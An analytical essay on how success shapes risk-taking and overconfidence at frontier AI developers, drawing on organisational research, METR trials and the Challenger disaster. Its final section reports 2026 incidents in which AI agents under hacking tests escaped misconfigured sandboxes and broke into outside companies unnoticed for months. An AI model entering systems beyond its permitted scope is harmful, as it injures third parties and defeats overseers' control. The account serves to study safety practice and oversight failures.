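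Suppose a familiar method earns 10 per use and can't improve. A new method earns 6 at first and 1 more with each use, up to 15. A company that tries the new method once earns 6 instead of 10 and goes back to the old one. If it had continued, the new method would have matched the old one on the fifth use and made up for the earlier losses by the ninth. The company doesn't have to be overconfident or complacent to go back, because the decision seems right after a single trial.

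The trap is weaker when the new method is much better or when people learn it quickly. It is stronger when an organisation chooses between methods quickly, because it then drops the new one before learning to use it. Levitt and March give the standard typewriter keyboard and the petrol engine as examples of technologies that may have lasted because of this trap. Experience also goes out of date. In a study of Illinois banks, *Red Queen Organizational Evolution* reports that recent experience of competition helped banks survive, but older experience made survival less likely.

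A company can also misjudge why it succeeded. When times are very good, nearly any strategy beats its target, and an organisation becomes committed to whatever it happened to be doing. Levitt and March call this superstitious learning. If demand for AI is rising for every developer, it is hard to tell from one company's growth whether its approach caused that growth, or whether it would have grown just as much with longer safety testing.

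### Do winners take more risks?

Keeping a strategy is different from taking risks, and the evidence on how success affects risk-taking is contradictory. In *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even*, Thaler and Johnson (1990) reported experiments with real money in which people became more willing to gamble after a gain. They named this the house-money effect, after the casino term for money won from the house. After a loss, people usually became more cautious, unless a gamble offered a chance to win the money back.

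The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. *How Do Prior Gains and Losses Affect Subsequent Risk Taking?*, a study of individual bettors at horse races, found that they made riskier bets after gains and mostly spent what they had won. In *Why are gainers more risk seeking*, Peng, Miao and Xiao (2013) proposed that losing money hurts less when people have just won it.

Suppose someone feels a loss twice as strongly as a gain of the same size, and can take a bet with an even chance of winning 12 or losing 10. With no earlier winnings, she values the bet at 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 20 = −4 and refuses. If she has just won 20 and sees a loss as giving back part of her winnings, she no longer feels it twice as strongly. She now values the bet at 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 10 = +1 and accepts. If she had won only 4, most of the loss would still come out of her own money, and she would refuse.

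Companies have a similar cushion called slack, the resources beyond what they need to keep operating. A rich company can afford experiments that a struggling one cannot, and can survive if they fail. Cyert and March recognised this kind of search, which can happen without a problem to solve.

Yet much of the research on companies finds that those below their aspirations take more risks and those above take fewer, as prospect theory would also predict. Similarly, March (1991) writes in *Exploration and exploitation* that theories usually assume the search for alternatives is weaker when the best known option is somewhat above the target and stronger when it is below.

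The findings on companies may be weaker evidence about successful companies than they seem. Audia and Greve (2006), in *Low Performance, Firm Size, and Factory Expansion in the Shipbuilding Industry*, point out that most studies assumed performance and risk were related in the same way above and below the aspiration level. For example, five companies might have results of −20, −10, 0, +10 and +20 relative to their aspirations, and risk scores of 9, 7, 5, 5 and 5. A straight line fitted to these points slopes downwards, so a researcher would report that better performance goes with less risk. But the slope comes entirely from the two companies that fell short, and the three that met their aspirations all take the same amount of risk.

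Several differences between the studies could explain the rest of the conflict, including whether people had already been paid their gains. In *Closing a mental account* (Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber, 2020), 203 participants bet up to €2 on each of four throws of a die, with a one-in-six chance of getting back seven times the stake. After the third throw, the researchers paid some participants their earnings and left the earnings of others on paper. Among participants who were ahead, those with paper gains bet 22 cents more on the last throw than those who had been paid. Those with paper gains almost never bet more than they had won, as one would expect if they were gambling with the house's money.

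The kind of bet also matters. Merkle and colleagues ran two more experiments, with 304 participants in total, in which the bets were either symmetrical or offered a likely small gain against an unlikely large loss. Participants with paper gains took no more risk in these experiments than those who had received their money. Past gains are less reassuring when a single loss could exceed them.

A company's willingness to take risks may also depend on how far its performance exceeds its aspiration. A company just above its aspiration may avoid risk because one bad result would put it below, while a company far above can take a loss and still remain above. This would make the most successful companies bolder than moderately successful ones, and a study that averaged over both groups could miss the difference.

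Researchers have often treated change and risk as the same thing. Kacperczyk, Beckman and Moliterno (2015), in *Disentangling Risk and Change*, tested them as separate responses to performance, using data on 3,225 American mutual funds. A fund manager can take more risk without changing strategy, by putting more money into the same few shares, or can change strategy to reduce risk. If success makes organisations less willing to change, the effect on risk depends on how risky their existing strategy was and whether it has since become riskier.

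### What the theory predicts for a leading AI developer

The strategy of a leading developer is to train a more capable model, sell access to it, and put the revenue and investment towards the next one. Keeping to that strategy is compatible with very different amounts of risk:

| | Less risk | More risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps the strategy** | Trains the next model, but waits for stronger safeguards | Trains the next model sooner, with less testing |
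| **Changes the strategy** | Stops at current capability and sells specialised tools | Stakes the company on an untried design |

The prediction for strategy is fairly clear: as long as revenue and test scores stay above a developer's aspirations, it will keep training more capable models and, as in the phone simulation, spend more each time. A developer could also do this for good reasons, because past success is evidence that the next model will sell. To show that success has made its managers less responsive, one would need signs such as that they consult critics less as results improve, or react more slowly to a warning than managers at a less successful company with the same information.

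A safety failure is a shortfall on a different measure, and the theory suggests that managers will look for solutions in the area where they fell short. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model in its research and OpenAI's additional monitoring both fit this prediction. Each changes how the company handles a model without changing its plan to build a better one. This may be the right response if the safeguards are good enough.

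Whether a successful developer persists also depends on whether it has a real aspiration level for safety. Audia and colleagues describe how Boeing's executives set a new kind of goal when the company already had the largest share of the aircraft market. They began to measure what share of airlines' aircraft were new, which led them to see older planes, including Boeing's own, as competition. By that measure Boeing still had room to improve, and it looked for large cost reductions. A developer with excellent sales could similarly set a target for how reliably its models stay within their instructions, and treat missing it as a failure of the company.

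Rising aspirations make it harder for a developer to slow down, but perhaps less than one might expect. In the earlier table, the company stops growing in period 3 and its surplus halves to 12.5, but it still succeeds by its own standards. A company that has been doubling its results has even more room to slow down. A pause does more damage to a company's position relative to rivals if they keep growing, which is one way competition changes the decision.

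The formula may underestimate the pressure, though, because it uses only past results. Successful participants in the phone simulation set much higher goals for the following year, and managers who measure themselves against such a goal or a promise to investors can be disappointed even by a record year.

Deregulated airlines could see in their accounts when an old strategy stopped working, but an AI developer might get no such warning. If more capable models become more dangerous but continue to sell, the developer's commercial results will stay above its aspirations while the case for its strategy weakens. It would then have to notice the change from its safety results, but noticing that conditions had changed did not make most of the students in the simulation any less likely to persist.

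Theories differ on how much risk a leader will take. Prospect theory and much of the research on companies suggest that a leader will be cautious. Slack and the house-money effect suggest a bolder leader, especially when its founders and investors have large gains on shares they have not sold. But in experiments, Merkle and colleagues found this boldness only for bets with a small chance of a large win. Such bets resemble an expensive attempt at a breakthrough product more than the release of a model that will probably earn money but might cause a disaster.

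A developer's next training run is therefore poor evidence of its attitude to risk. Its safety margins are more informative: how long it tests a model, how much access it allows during testing, and which results would make it withhold a release. Shortening tests as its lead grows would support the house-money account, while lengthening them would fit the more cautious prediction, even if each model is larger than the last.

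## Overconfidence learned from winning

In the phone-company simulation, the more successful participants were more confident in their ability. Their confidence may have been justified, because success is evidence of skill. Overconfidence means overrating one's ability, overrating oneself relative to others, or being too sure of one's estimates. A frontier developer that has done well for several years could be making any or none of these mistakes.

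### Three forms of overconfidence

Moore and Healy (2008) pointed out in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* that researchers had used "overconfidence" for three different errors. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, as when a student believes he got five quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is wrongly thinking you did better than others, as when he believes he came top of the class but half the class beat him. Overprecision is excessive certainty. When researchers ask people to estimate quantities such as the length of the Nile by giving ranges they are 90% sure contain the right answer, the ranges contain it less than half the time.

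Anthropic's executives could make each of these errors:

| Form | Possible belief | When it would be overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimation | Careful practice can make the risks of our models very small | Anthropic's actual practice leaves a larger risk |
| Overplacement | We are more careful than the companies that would lead if we stopped | Those companies are just as careful |
| Overprecision | We are 90% sure that this release carries a risk between 0.1% and 0.5% | The true risk falls outside such ranges far more than one time in ten |

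Anthropic has claimed that careful practice can make the risks very small, but the range in the last row is invented. Nobody can call these beliefs overconfident without knowing how large the risks are or how careful the rivals would be.

The three errors also affect decisions differently. Overestimation makes continuing look safer than it is. Overplacement makes stopping look harmful, because the company believes a less careful one would take over. Overprecision makes waiting for more evidence seem pointless. In the first section's example, the company should stop if the chance of disaster is above 10%. An executive who is certain that the chance is 2% has no reason to delay for another test, since no result could change her mind. If she thinks it could be anywhere from 0.1% to 15%, the test may be worth the delay.

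People who make one of these errors do not necessarily make the others. Moore and Healy found that on hard tasks people overestimate their own performance but think they did worse than others. On easy tasks they underestimate their performance but think they did better than others. They explain this without assuming any vanity. Suppose everyone expects to score 5 on a ten-question quiz. Afterwards, a student has a rough impression of how she did and a much vaguer idea of how the others did. She might reasonably move her estimate of her own score three quarters of the way from 5 towards her impression, and her estimate of theirs only half of the way:

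| | Everyone's true score | Her estimate of her own score | Her estimate of the others' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy quiz | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Hard quiz | 1 | 2 | 3 |

On the easy quiz, she wrongly believes she beat the others, although she reasoned sensibly from what she knew. An AI developer is in a similar position, because it knows its own safety tests in detail but knows its rivals' tests mainly from what they publish. If its tests go better than expected, it may conclude it is safer than its rivals even when theirs went equally well.

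### Competing against people who also think they are good

Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, tested whether overconfidence leads people to enter too many contests. In each round, participants decided separately whether to enter a market with room for a fixed number of winners. The top-ranked entrants, up to that number, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. If a market had room for four and nine people entered, the four winners gained $50 in total and the five losers lost $50, so entrants as a group broke even. With ten entrants, the group lost $10.

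The researchers ranked entrants at random in some rounds and by their performance on trivia or logic puzzles in others. More people entered when skill determined the ranking, and entrants earned less as a group. The same people faced both kinds of round, so a general taste for gambling could not explain the extra entry.

For some sessions, Camerer and Lovallo told potential recruits that they would earn more money if they did well at trivia. The volunteers were therefore mostly people who thought they were good at trivia, and each would compete against others who thought the same. They chose to enter the competition even more often than participants in other sessions, as if they were still competing with ordinary students. They forecast the number of entrants fairly well but overlooked how good those rivals were likely to be, which Camerer and Lovallo called reference group neglect.

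Overplacement is one possible explanation, but some participants may simply have enjoyed competing at something they felt good at. Chip Heath and Amos Tversky (1991) found that people prefer to bet on their own judgement in areas they know well, even when a game of chance offers equal odds. How hard the task looks also matters. In later entry experiments, which Collins describes in *Overconfidence* (a chapter on the behavioural economics of the subject), too few people entered markets that looked difficult.

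Frontier AI looks difficult, so this research does not predict that every company will want to build it. But the companies that do try resemble the trivia volunteers, because their founders already believed they were unusually good at building AI, or at building it safely. A founder who compares her company's safety work with an ordinary software firm's may be right that hers is better, but wrong to conclude that it is also better than other frontier developers'.

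### How people learn to overrate themselves

*Learning to Be Overconfident* (Simon Gervais and Terrance Odean, 2001) describes how winning can produce overconfidence. In its model, a trader does not know how skilled he is and has to infer it from his record. He learns correctly from his failures but gives his successes too much weight. Psychologists call this self-attribution bias, the habit of crediting success to oneself and blaming failure on circumstances.

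Suppose a skilled forecaster is right 70% of the time and an unskilled one 50%, and a new forecaster thinks it equally likely that she is either. Her odds of being skilled start at 1 to 1. Each success should multiply them by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. If she overweights success by a factor of 1.5, she multiplies them by 2.1 instead:

| Successes in a row | Correct belief that she is skilled | Biased belief |
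|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 58% | 68% |
| 2 | 66% | 82% |
| 3 | 73% | 90% |

The effect on her confidence in her next forecast is smaller. She expects to be right 68% of the time, when the correct belief would lead her to expect 65%. If talent makes only a modest difference to the result, someone can greatly overrate her talent and still be only slightly wrong about her chances on the next attempt.

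A failure multiplies her odds of being skilled by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, with or without the bias. Suppose she is unskilled and gets five forecasts right and five wrong. The correct probability that she is skilled has fallen to 29%, but her biased estimate has risen to 76%. Each pair of one success and one failure multiplies her biased odds by 2.1 × 0.6 = 1.26, so she becomes more confident in her skill as she continues. With these figures, she would eventually learn that she is unskilled only if she overweighted success by a factor of less than about 1.19.

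For a skilled forecaster, the bias matters less over time. After 50 forecasts with 35 successes, the forecaster should already be 98% sure of being skilled, which leaves little room to exaggerate. Gervais and Odean therefore expect overconfidence to be greatest early in a career, among people who have had a few quick wins, and to fade with experience unless the bias is too strong.

The bias does the most harm when each success is weak evidence. The developer in the first section began by thinking that a 2% and a 0.2% chance of catastrophe per release were equally likely, and five releases without a catastrophe raised the probability of the lower figure only to about 52%. If the bias also multiplies the odds of the lower figure by 1.5 after each release, the developer becomes about 89% sure of it. Almost all of that added confidence comes from the bias, because a release without a catastrophe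 was very likely either way. If the developer's first failure is the catastrophe, it will have had no earlier failures to correct its overconfidence, as a trader would.

In this calculation, every uneventful release counts as a success to be proud of. A developer might instead, correctly, see such a release as normal and learn almost nothing from it. Incidents that did little harm are harder to interpret, and people can draw opposite lessons from them.

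### Chief executives who keep buying companies

Gervais and Odean's prediction is easier to test on company takeovers than on AI releases, because a chief executive may buy several companies and the buyer's share price gives a quick, rough estimate of what investors think of each deal. Billett and Qian's *Are Overconfident CEOs Born or Made?* followed individual chief executives' deals, which took place between 1980 and 2002, according to a press release on Newswise. A chief executive's first acquisition left the buyer's value roughly unchanged on average, while later ones reduced it by 1.5%.

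Chief executives whose earlier acquisitions had done well were more likely to buy another company, but their later acquisitions lost value. If the earlier results had come from skill at choosing companies, the later deals should have been better. Billett and Qian suggest that success after an acquisition was probably due to chance, and that some chief executives mistook it for skill.

They also found that chief executives bought more of their own company's shares before later deals than before first ones. Someone who expected a deal to lose value would have little reason to do that, so this is fairly good evidence that the chief executives believed in their deals. If they had kept buying companies for the pay and status of running a bigger one, even if shareholders lost, the problem would have been incentives rather than misjudgement. Petmezas and Doukas, in *Acquisitions, Overconfident Managers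 and Self-attribution Bias*, also found support for self-attribution. However, one of their two measures of overconfidence was making many deals, which required them to assume that frequent buyers are overconfident.

Others think that learning, rather than overconfidence, explains the falling returns. Aktas, de Bodt and Roll (2009), in *Learning, hubris and corporate serial acquisitions*, showed in a theoretical model that returns should decline from deal to deal even if chief executives are rational and learning. For example, a first-time buyer who can't judge a target's value well might offer 80 for a company worth about 100, to leave room for error. With experience, she judges value more accurately and can safely offer 95. She then wins more deals but gains less on each because her judgment has improved.

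Aktas, de Bodt and Roll (2011) later studied large American takeovers in *Serial acquirer bidding* and found that chief executives consider investors' reactions to their earlier deals when they bid again. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that successful acquirers stop listening to investors. But learning more easily explains why gains shrink towards zero than why deals lose money on average, since a rational buyer acting in shareholders' interests would decline a deal she expected to lose money.

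A 1.5% fall in the share price when a deal is announced may not mean that the deal lost value or that the chief executive chose badly. Across more than 47,000 acquisitions announced between 1980 and 2018, the share-price reaction had no meaningful correlation with several measures of the value the deals later created.

*When Overconfident CEOs Deliver Higher Returns* (2026) argues that overconfident chief executives can earn higher returns during acquisition waves, when many companies are buying others at once. The current AI boom resembles such a wave in that a company that hesitates can lose customers and researchers. But shareholder returns leave out most of the harm from an AI disaster, so confidence that is profitable for a developer may still be dangerous for everyone else.

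### When the most optimistic party acts

Suppose five developers must each decide whether to release a kind of model that would do more harm than good. Its true value to the world is −10, but nobody knows that. Each developer makes its own estimate, which is right on average but has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10. A developer releases the model if its estimate is above zero.

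Each developer has about a 16% chance of making that mistake, but the chance that at least one of the five does is about 58%, and one release may be enough to cause the harm. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this the unilateralist's curse and showed that it happens even if all the parties care only about the common good. The developer that acts will usually have overestimated the benefit, though none of the five generally tended to do so and none had learned anything from past success.

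In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) starts from the similar winner's curse at auctions, where the bidder who values an item most wins it and may therefore pay too much. A bidder who knows about the curse can bid less. Likewise, a developer can ask why four others with similar information have held back, and trust its own estimate less if it has no good answer. Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, under which each party gives weight to the others' judgement before acting alone.

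The calculation assumes that the developers make independent errors. But they hire from the same pool of people, read the same research and use similar tests, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, the chance of a release would fall back to 16%, though all five would then make the same mistakes. The reverse problem would arise if each developer could veto the others, because the most pessimistic one would decide.

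Deferring to others can also prevent good as well as harm, because people who acted against the prevailing view have sometimes been right. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, notes the original paper's admission that historical experience does not clearly support the principle of deferring. The case for deferring is stronger when one party's mistake would be irreversible and would affect everyone.

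Learned overconfidence can be hard to distinguish from selection. If the head of a leading AI company is more optimistic about safety than most researchers, her success may have made her so, or she may have founded the company because she was already optimistic. Researchers would have to track her confidence over time to tell which. If she learned overconfidence from winning, her confidence should rise after each success by more than the evidence supports, whereas under selection it should already have been high before the company had achieved anything.

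Even the takeover studies have this problem. Chief executives whose first deal was lucky are probably overrepresented among those who make a second. Their later results would then look worse by comparison, even if their confidence had never changed.

A developer that has learned to overrate itself needs a more honest account of its own record, including how much of its success was luck. Such an account would not protect against the unilateralist's curse, because a perfectly calibrated developer can still be the one whose estimate errs most on the optimistic side.

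### METR's trial: slower work that felt faster

The people who work on AI can check some of their beliefs about it against measurements. METR, the evaluator that compared developers' safety policies, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers between February and June 2025. It went as follows:

1. Each programmer listed real tasks from an open-source project that he or she already worked on. There were 246 in all, most of them an hour or two long.
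2. They estimated how long each task would take with AI tools and without.
3. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task.
4. They did the work and recorded the time. At the end, they estimated how much AI had helped.

Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Willison, who blogs about programming with AI, noted that afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI.

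METR (2026) later gave a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the slowdown, so the true effect could have been small. But even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving that the programmers believed in, even though they were experts who had just finished familiar work. Willison's theory is that getting a large benefit from AI tools takes more practice than people expect, which could explain why the programmers were slow but not why they failed to notice.

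METR began a second study in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. AI now appeared to shorten tasks by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include a slowdown of up to 9%, so neither figure is reliable on its own.

Programmers' enthusiasm for AI also distorted the results. Some refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. The study therefore probably missed the people and tasks that gained most from AI. METR thinks AI sped programmers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but cannot say by how much.

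The programmers seem to have known something about where AI would help, even if they misjudged how much. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how much AI had changed the value of their work. METR's *Featured Research* reports a median answer of 1.4 to 2 times, but warns that there are reasons to doubt the size of the gain. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, METR's research staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They knew about the earlier misperception, which may have made them more careful. AI may also have helped less with their kind of work, and a survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

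The 2025 trial is strong evidence that skilled people can misjudge how much AI helps them. It is weaker evidence for learned overconfidence, because METR did not vary how successful the programmers had been. The programmers also overrated the help they got from a tool, not exactly their own skill.

### Faster employees and a faster company

Anthropic faces the same question about its own research. In 2026, its staff estimated how much Claude had raised their productivity, and the company separately found no sustained doubling of its overall progress. An employee could correctly report a large gain without contradicting that finding.

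Suppose coding takes up 40% of the time needed to get a research result, and AI makes coding four times as fast. Coding now takes 10% of the original time. The other 60%, which might include waiting for experiments to run, deciding what to try and checking the answers, is unchanged. The whole process takes 70% of the original time, so research goes about 1.4 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, research would go only about 1.7 times as fast. For a fourfold speedup in coding to double the overall pace, coding would have to make up two thirds of the original time.

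AI may also change which tasks employees do. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to quickly build an interactive dashboard for her data. Building it by hand might have taken days, so she can truthfully say that AI made the task many times faster. But without AI she might never have built it, and it may improve her research only slightly. METR therefore tried to measure gains in value rather than speed in its survey.

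Self-reports can still be too high, as the 2025 trial showed, but the gap between individual estimates and company-wide progress doesn't measure that error. Measuring how much Anthropic's employees overrate their gains would require comparing their estimates with how long the same tasks take without Claude.

Executives who hear that everyone is working several times faster might expect safety research to keep up with more capable models. They would be wrong if the slow part of that research is watching how a model behaves over weeks of use, or waiting for computing power to run tests.

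### Being right about capability and right about safety

One reply is that people have often underestimated AI. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI's score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They predicted about 13% by the middle of 2022, but the best system scored about 50%. If developers correctly expected faster progress than their critics did, they may deserve some trust in what they say about risk.

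A forecast can be too low and overconfident at the same time. The forecasters thought a score as high as 50% was extremely unlikely, so they were also too certain of their estimates, an error called overprecision. Underestimating progress can also create a safety risk, because a company designs its safeguards for the abilities it expects a model to have. If the model turns out to be more capable, those safeguards may be too weak.

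Developers whose capability forecasts were accurate deserve more trust, but forecasts of catastrophic risk are harder to check. A developer that predicts a test score learns the answer within months and can make hundreds of such predictions. A developer that estimates a 1% chance of catastrophe per release has an 82% chance of seeing none in its first 20 releases if it is right. It still has a 36% chance if the true risk is 5%, so it could underestimate the risk by a factor of five without finding out.

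Confidence also varies with the task. When researchers tested the same people on baseball forecasts, visual puzzles and guesses of other people's weight, overestimation and overplacement were not stable from one task to the next. Good judgement about training models may help with some safety questions, such as which abilities a larger model will have. It is less useful for predicting whether an agent will exceed its permissions or how a society will cope with a new kind of cyberattack.

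Developers could make some of their safety beliefs easier to check by recording forecasts. Before testing a model, a company could write down how often it expects the model to break out of its assigned limits, then compare that with the result. Accurate forecasts of frequent, minor failures would not show that the company was right about rare disasters. But if it repeatedly predicted too few minor failures, it would have good reason to widen its estimate of the risk of disaster.

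## Near misses and accepted departures from safety rules

Disasters are rare, so organisations have to learn about their likelihood mostly from smaller failures. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, partly by luck. It can make people more careful if they take it as a warning, or less careful if they take it as proof that their precautions work.

### What a record without disasters can show

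Suppose a developer has released twenty models without a catastrophe, and every release carried the same risk. If that risk was 14%, the developer had about a 5% chance of getting through all twenty, because 0.86^20 is about 0.05. At 95% confidence, the record is therefore compatible with a risk of up to about 14% per release. For n releases the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n):

| Releases without a catastrophe | Highest risk per release compatible with the record |
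|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

Twenty clean releases fit a risk of zero even better than a risk of 14%, so these limits are not estimates of the risk. A developer may have other grounds for thinking that the risk is tiny, but it needs those grounds, because lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 clean releases.

The calculation also assumes that all the releases were alike, but AI models change quickly. If fifteen of the twenty models could only answer questions and the last five could act on their own, only those five releases provide much evidence about the danger of models that act, and the limit for five releases is 45%.

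The risk of a catastrophe can also grow while none occurs. Suppose the risk doubles with each release and reaches 10% at the twentieth. The developer would still have had an 81% chance of completing all twenty releases without a catastrophe, because the early ones carried almost no risk, but the next release would carry a risk of 20%. Better safeguards could instead make the risk fall, and a record without catastrophes is weak evidence of whether it is rising or falling.

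A near miss provides more information about risk than a clean release does. In the first section's example, five clean releases left a 2% and a 0.2% chance of catastrophe per release almost equally likely. If near misses are ten times as common as catastrophes, and one of the five releases had a near miss, the probability that the 2% figure is correct rises to about 80%. A developer that counts the near miss as a fifth success will lower its estimate of the risk when it should raise it.

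That result depends on near misses and catastrophes having similar causes. If a near miss came from a fault that could never lead to anything worse, it would reveal much less.

### How people judge a lucky escape

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether people treat near misses as successes. In their first study, students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated the manager of a space project. Each participant read that the mission had succeeded, escaped failure by luck, or failed. They rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, but differently after a failure.

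In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley examined what people do after a near miss. Participants ran a simulated Mars rover and had to choose between driving on in dangerous weather and waiting. Everyone saw the same data on how often the rover failed, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group felt safer and chose the riskier option more often.

Some of this may have been reasonable, since a participant who doubted the stated failure rate could treat a few safe journeys as evidence that it was too high. But a few journeys should not change anyone's estimate by much, as the table of clean releases shows.

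Whether a near miss makes people bolder or more cautious depends on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risk the next time, while people who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. Two companies can therefore respond to the same event in opposite ways.

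### Trimming the safety margin

An organisation can also use its successes as a reason to cut precautions, which Starbuck and Milliken (1988) called fine-tuning in *Challenger*. Engineers build in a margin of safety because they can't predict everything that will happen to a design. Managers have to control costs and keep to schedules, and they take each success as a sign that the margin was larger than necessary. They trim it, and when the next attempt also succeeds, they trim it again.

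Suppose a part can bear three times its expected load, and managers reduce its strength by 10% after every successful use. After ten cuts it can still bear 1.05 times the load, so every cut has looked justified. The eleventh cut reduces its strength to 0.94 times the load, and the part breaks at the next use. Each success showed that the margin at the time was sufficient, but the managers could not infer from it that a smaller margin would be.

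Starbuck and Milliken argue that organisations keep trimming safety margins until something serious fails. They don't assume that anyone is careless, since engineers and managers are both trying to learn from experience while pursuing partly different goals. Trimming can also be the right decision, because an organisation that never reduced a margin would waste money on precautions it didn't need. It could reduce margins safely if it measured how close each attempt came to failing.

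### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber rings were supposed to seal the joints of its booster rockets, and one of the seals let hot gas escape. The 24 earlier shuttle missions had all returned safely, but engineers had found heat damage to the rings after several of them.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that NASA had taken the success of earlier flights with damaged seals as evidence of safety, when the damage was a warning. NASA had claimed a safety factor of three because the damage went only a third of the way through a seal. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. The beam was designed not to crack at all, so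 the bridge has no safety factor.

He also reported that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The 24 successful missions could not have justified the managers' figure because, by the same formula as before, they were compatible with a risk of up to 12% per flight.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanation of how NASA came to accept the damage, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She called it the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of departures from a safety standard because none has yet led to disaster. She traced a sequence that recurred over several years:

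1. Engineers found damage that the design did not allow for.
2. They formally acknowledged it as a risk.
3. They analysed it and concluded that the seals would still work.
4. NASA accepted the risk, and the damage became part of what everyone expected.
5. The shuttle flew and returned, which seemed to confirm the analysis.

According to Vaughan, the people involved mostly followed NASA's procedures and believed the shuttle was safe to fly. Accepting the damage once also made it harder to object later. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in weather much colder than at any earlier launch. They could not prove that cold would make the seals fail, and their own managers overruled them.

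The commission found that all four earlier flights with seal temperatures of 63°F (17°C) or below had damaged seals, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above. Although every flight had succeeded, comparing those with and without seal damage could have revealed the danger of cold.

Critics dispute how much Vaughan's concept explains. Slater and Pomeroy (2024), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, object to accounts that concentrate on a single cause, such as normalization of deviance, and instead analyse the whole system, including how its parts interacted. The engineers' protest also shows that not everyone at the time regarded the danger as normal, though some of them had accepted earlier flights. Schedule pressure gave managers a reason to launch whatever they believed about the risk, so incentives may explain part of what looks like a mistaken belief.

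Another difficulty is that engineers in any complex project accept many unexpected results that never cause an accident, and people call this deviance only after a disaster. To apply the concept before a disaster, one has to ask whether an organisation learned why a departure from its standard was harmless or only noticed that nothing bad had happened.

### Learning from failed launches

Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai used orbital launches to study whether organisations learn more from failures than from successes. Their study, summarised in strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, including 426 failures. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those that had not. After a year, organisations retained 89% of what they had learned from a failure, but only 34% of what they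 had learned from a success.

Madsen and Desai illustrate the difference with two shuttle flights. In 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off during the launch of Atlantis and damaged a booster, but the mission succeeded and NASA did little to investigate. Early the next year, foam damage destroyed Columbia and killed its crew of seven. NASA then suspended flights, and a major investigation recommended 29 changes.

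NASA lost Challenger 17 years before Columbia. If it kept 89% of the lesson each year, only about 14% would have remained by the second accident. This calculation assumes that organisations forget at a constant rate, which the study's model may not support over so long a period, but it suggests that organisations have to keep reinforcing even the lessons of a disaster.

The study has limits. An organisation that fails through bad luck will tend to do better afterwards even if it learns nothing, and a government may give a failed programme more money and time, which could also improve its results. Madsen and Desai accept that organisations in other fields may learn from success, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). Desai advises managers to study small failures and near misses so that they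 can learn without a large one. This advice matters most where the first large failure could be irreversible.

### The test breaches of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from several developers entered the computer systems of outside organisations during tests of their hacking abilities. The developers meant the tests to run in sealed environments with fictional targets, but a misconfiguration left the environments connected to the internet. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that the Israeli firm Irregular was involved in the tests at Anthropic, Google and Meta.

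| Breaches | When they happened | When the developer found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one incident | January | August | 9 September |
| Anthropic, three incidents | April onwards | 24 July | 30 July |
| Google, three incidents | May | Late July | After 12 September |
| Meta | — | — | By August |

The earlier breaches could not have changed how developers ran the later tests, because no developer noticed them at the time. Anthropic did not notice its January breach for about seven months. If it had found the breach within a few days, it would have had months to check its test environments before the April incident and could have warned Irregular's other customers.

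An accident at a competitor prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic began its search two days later and stopped all its cyber tests the same day, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had received no complaints from the victims, and the two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

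Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found six that had led to a breach, or about one in 23,500. But the search missed some runs that had internet access. In its September follow-up, Anthropic said it had found the January incident while gathering records for METR's planned independent review of the breaches. It then widened the search to about 481 million records, and the total remained at four incidents (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*).

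A clean record is therefore only as reliable as the search for breaches. Until July, Anthropic would have counted its cyber tests as free of such breaches, and any statistics based on that record would have been wrong from the start.

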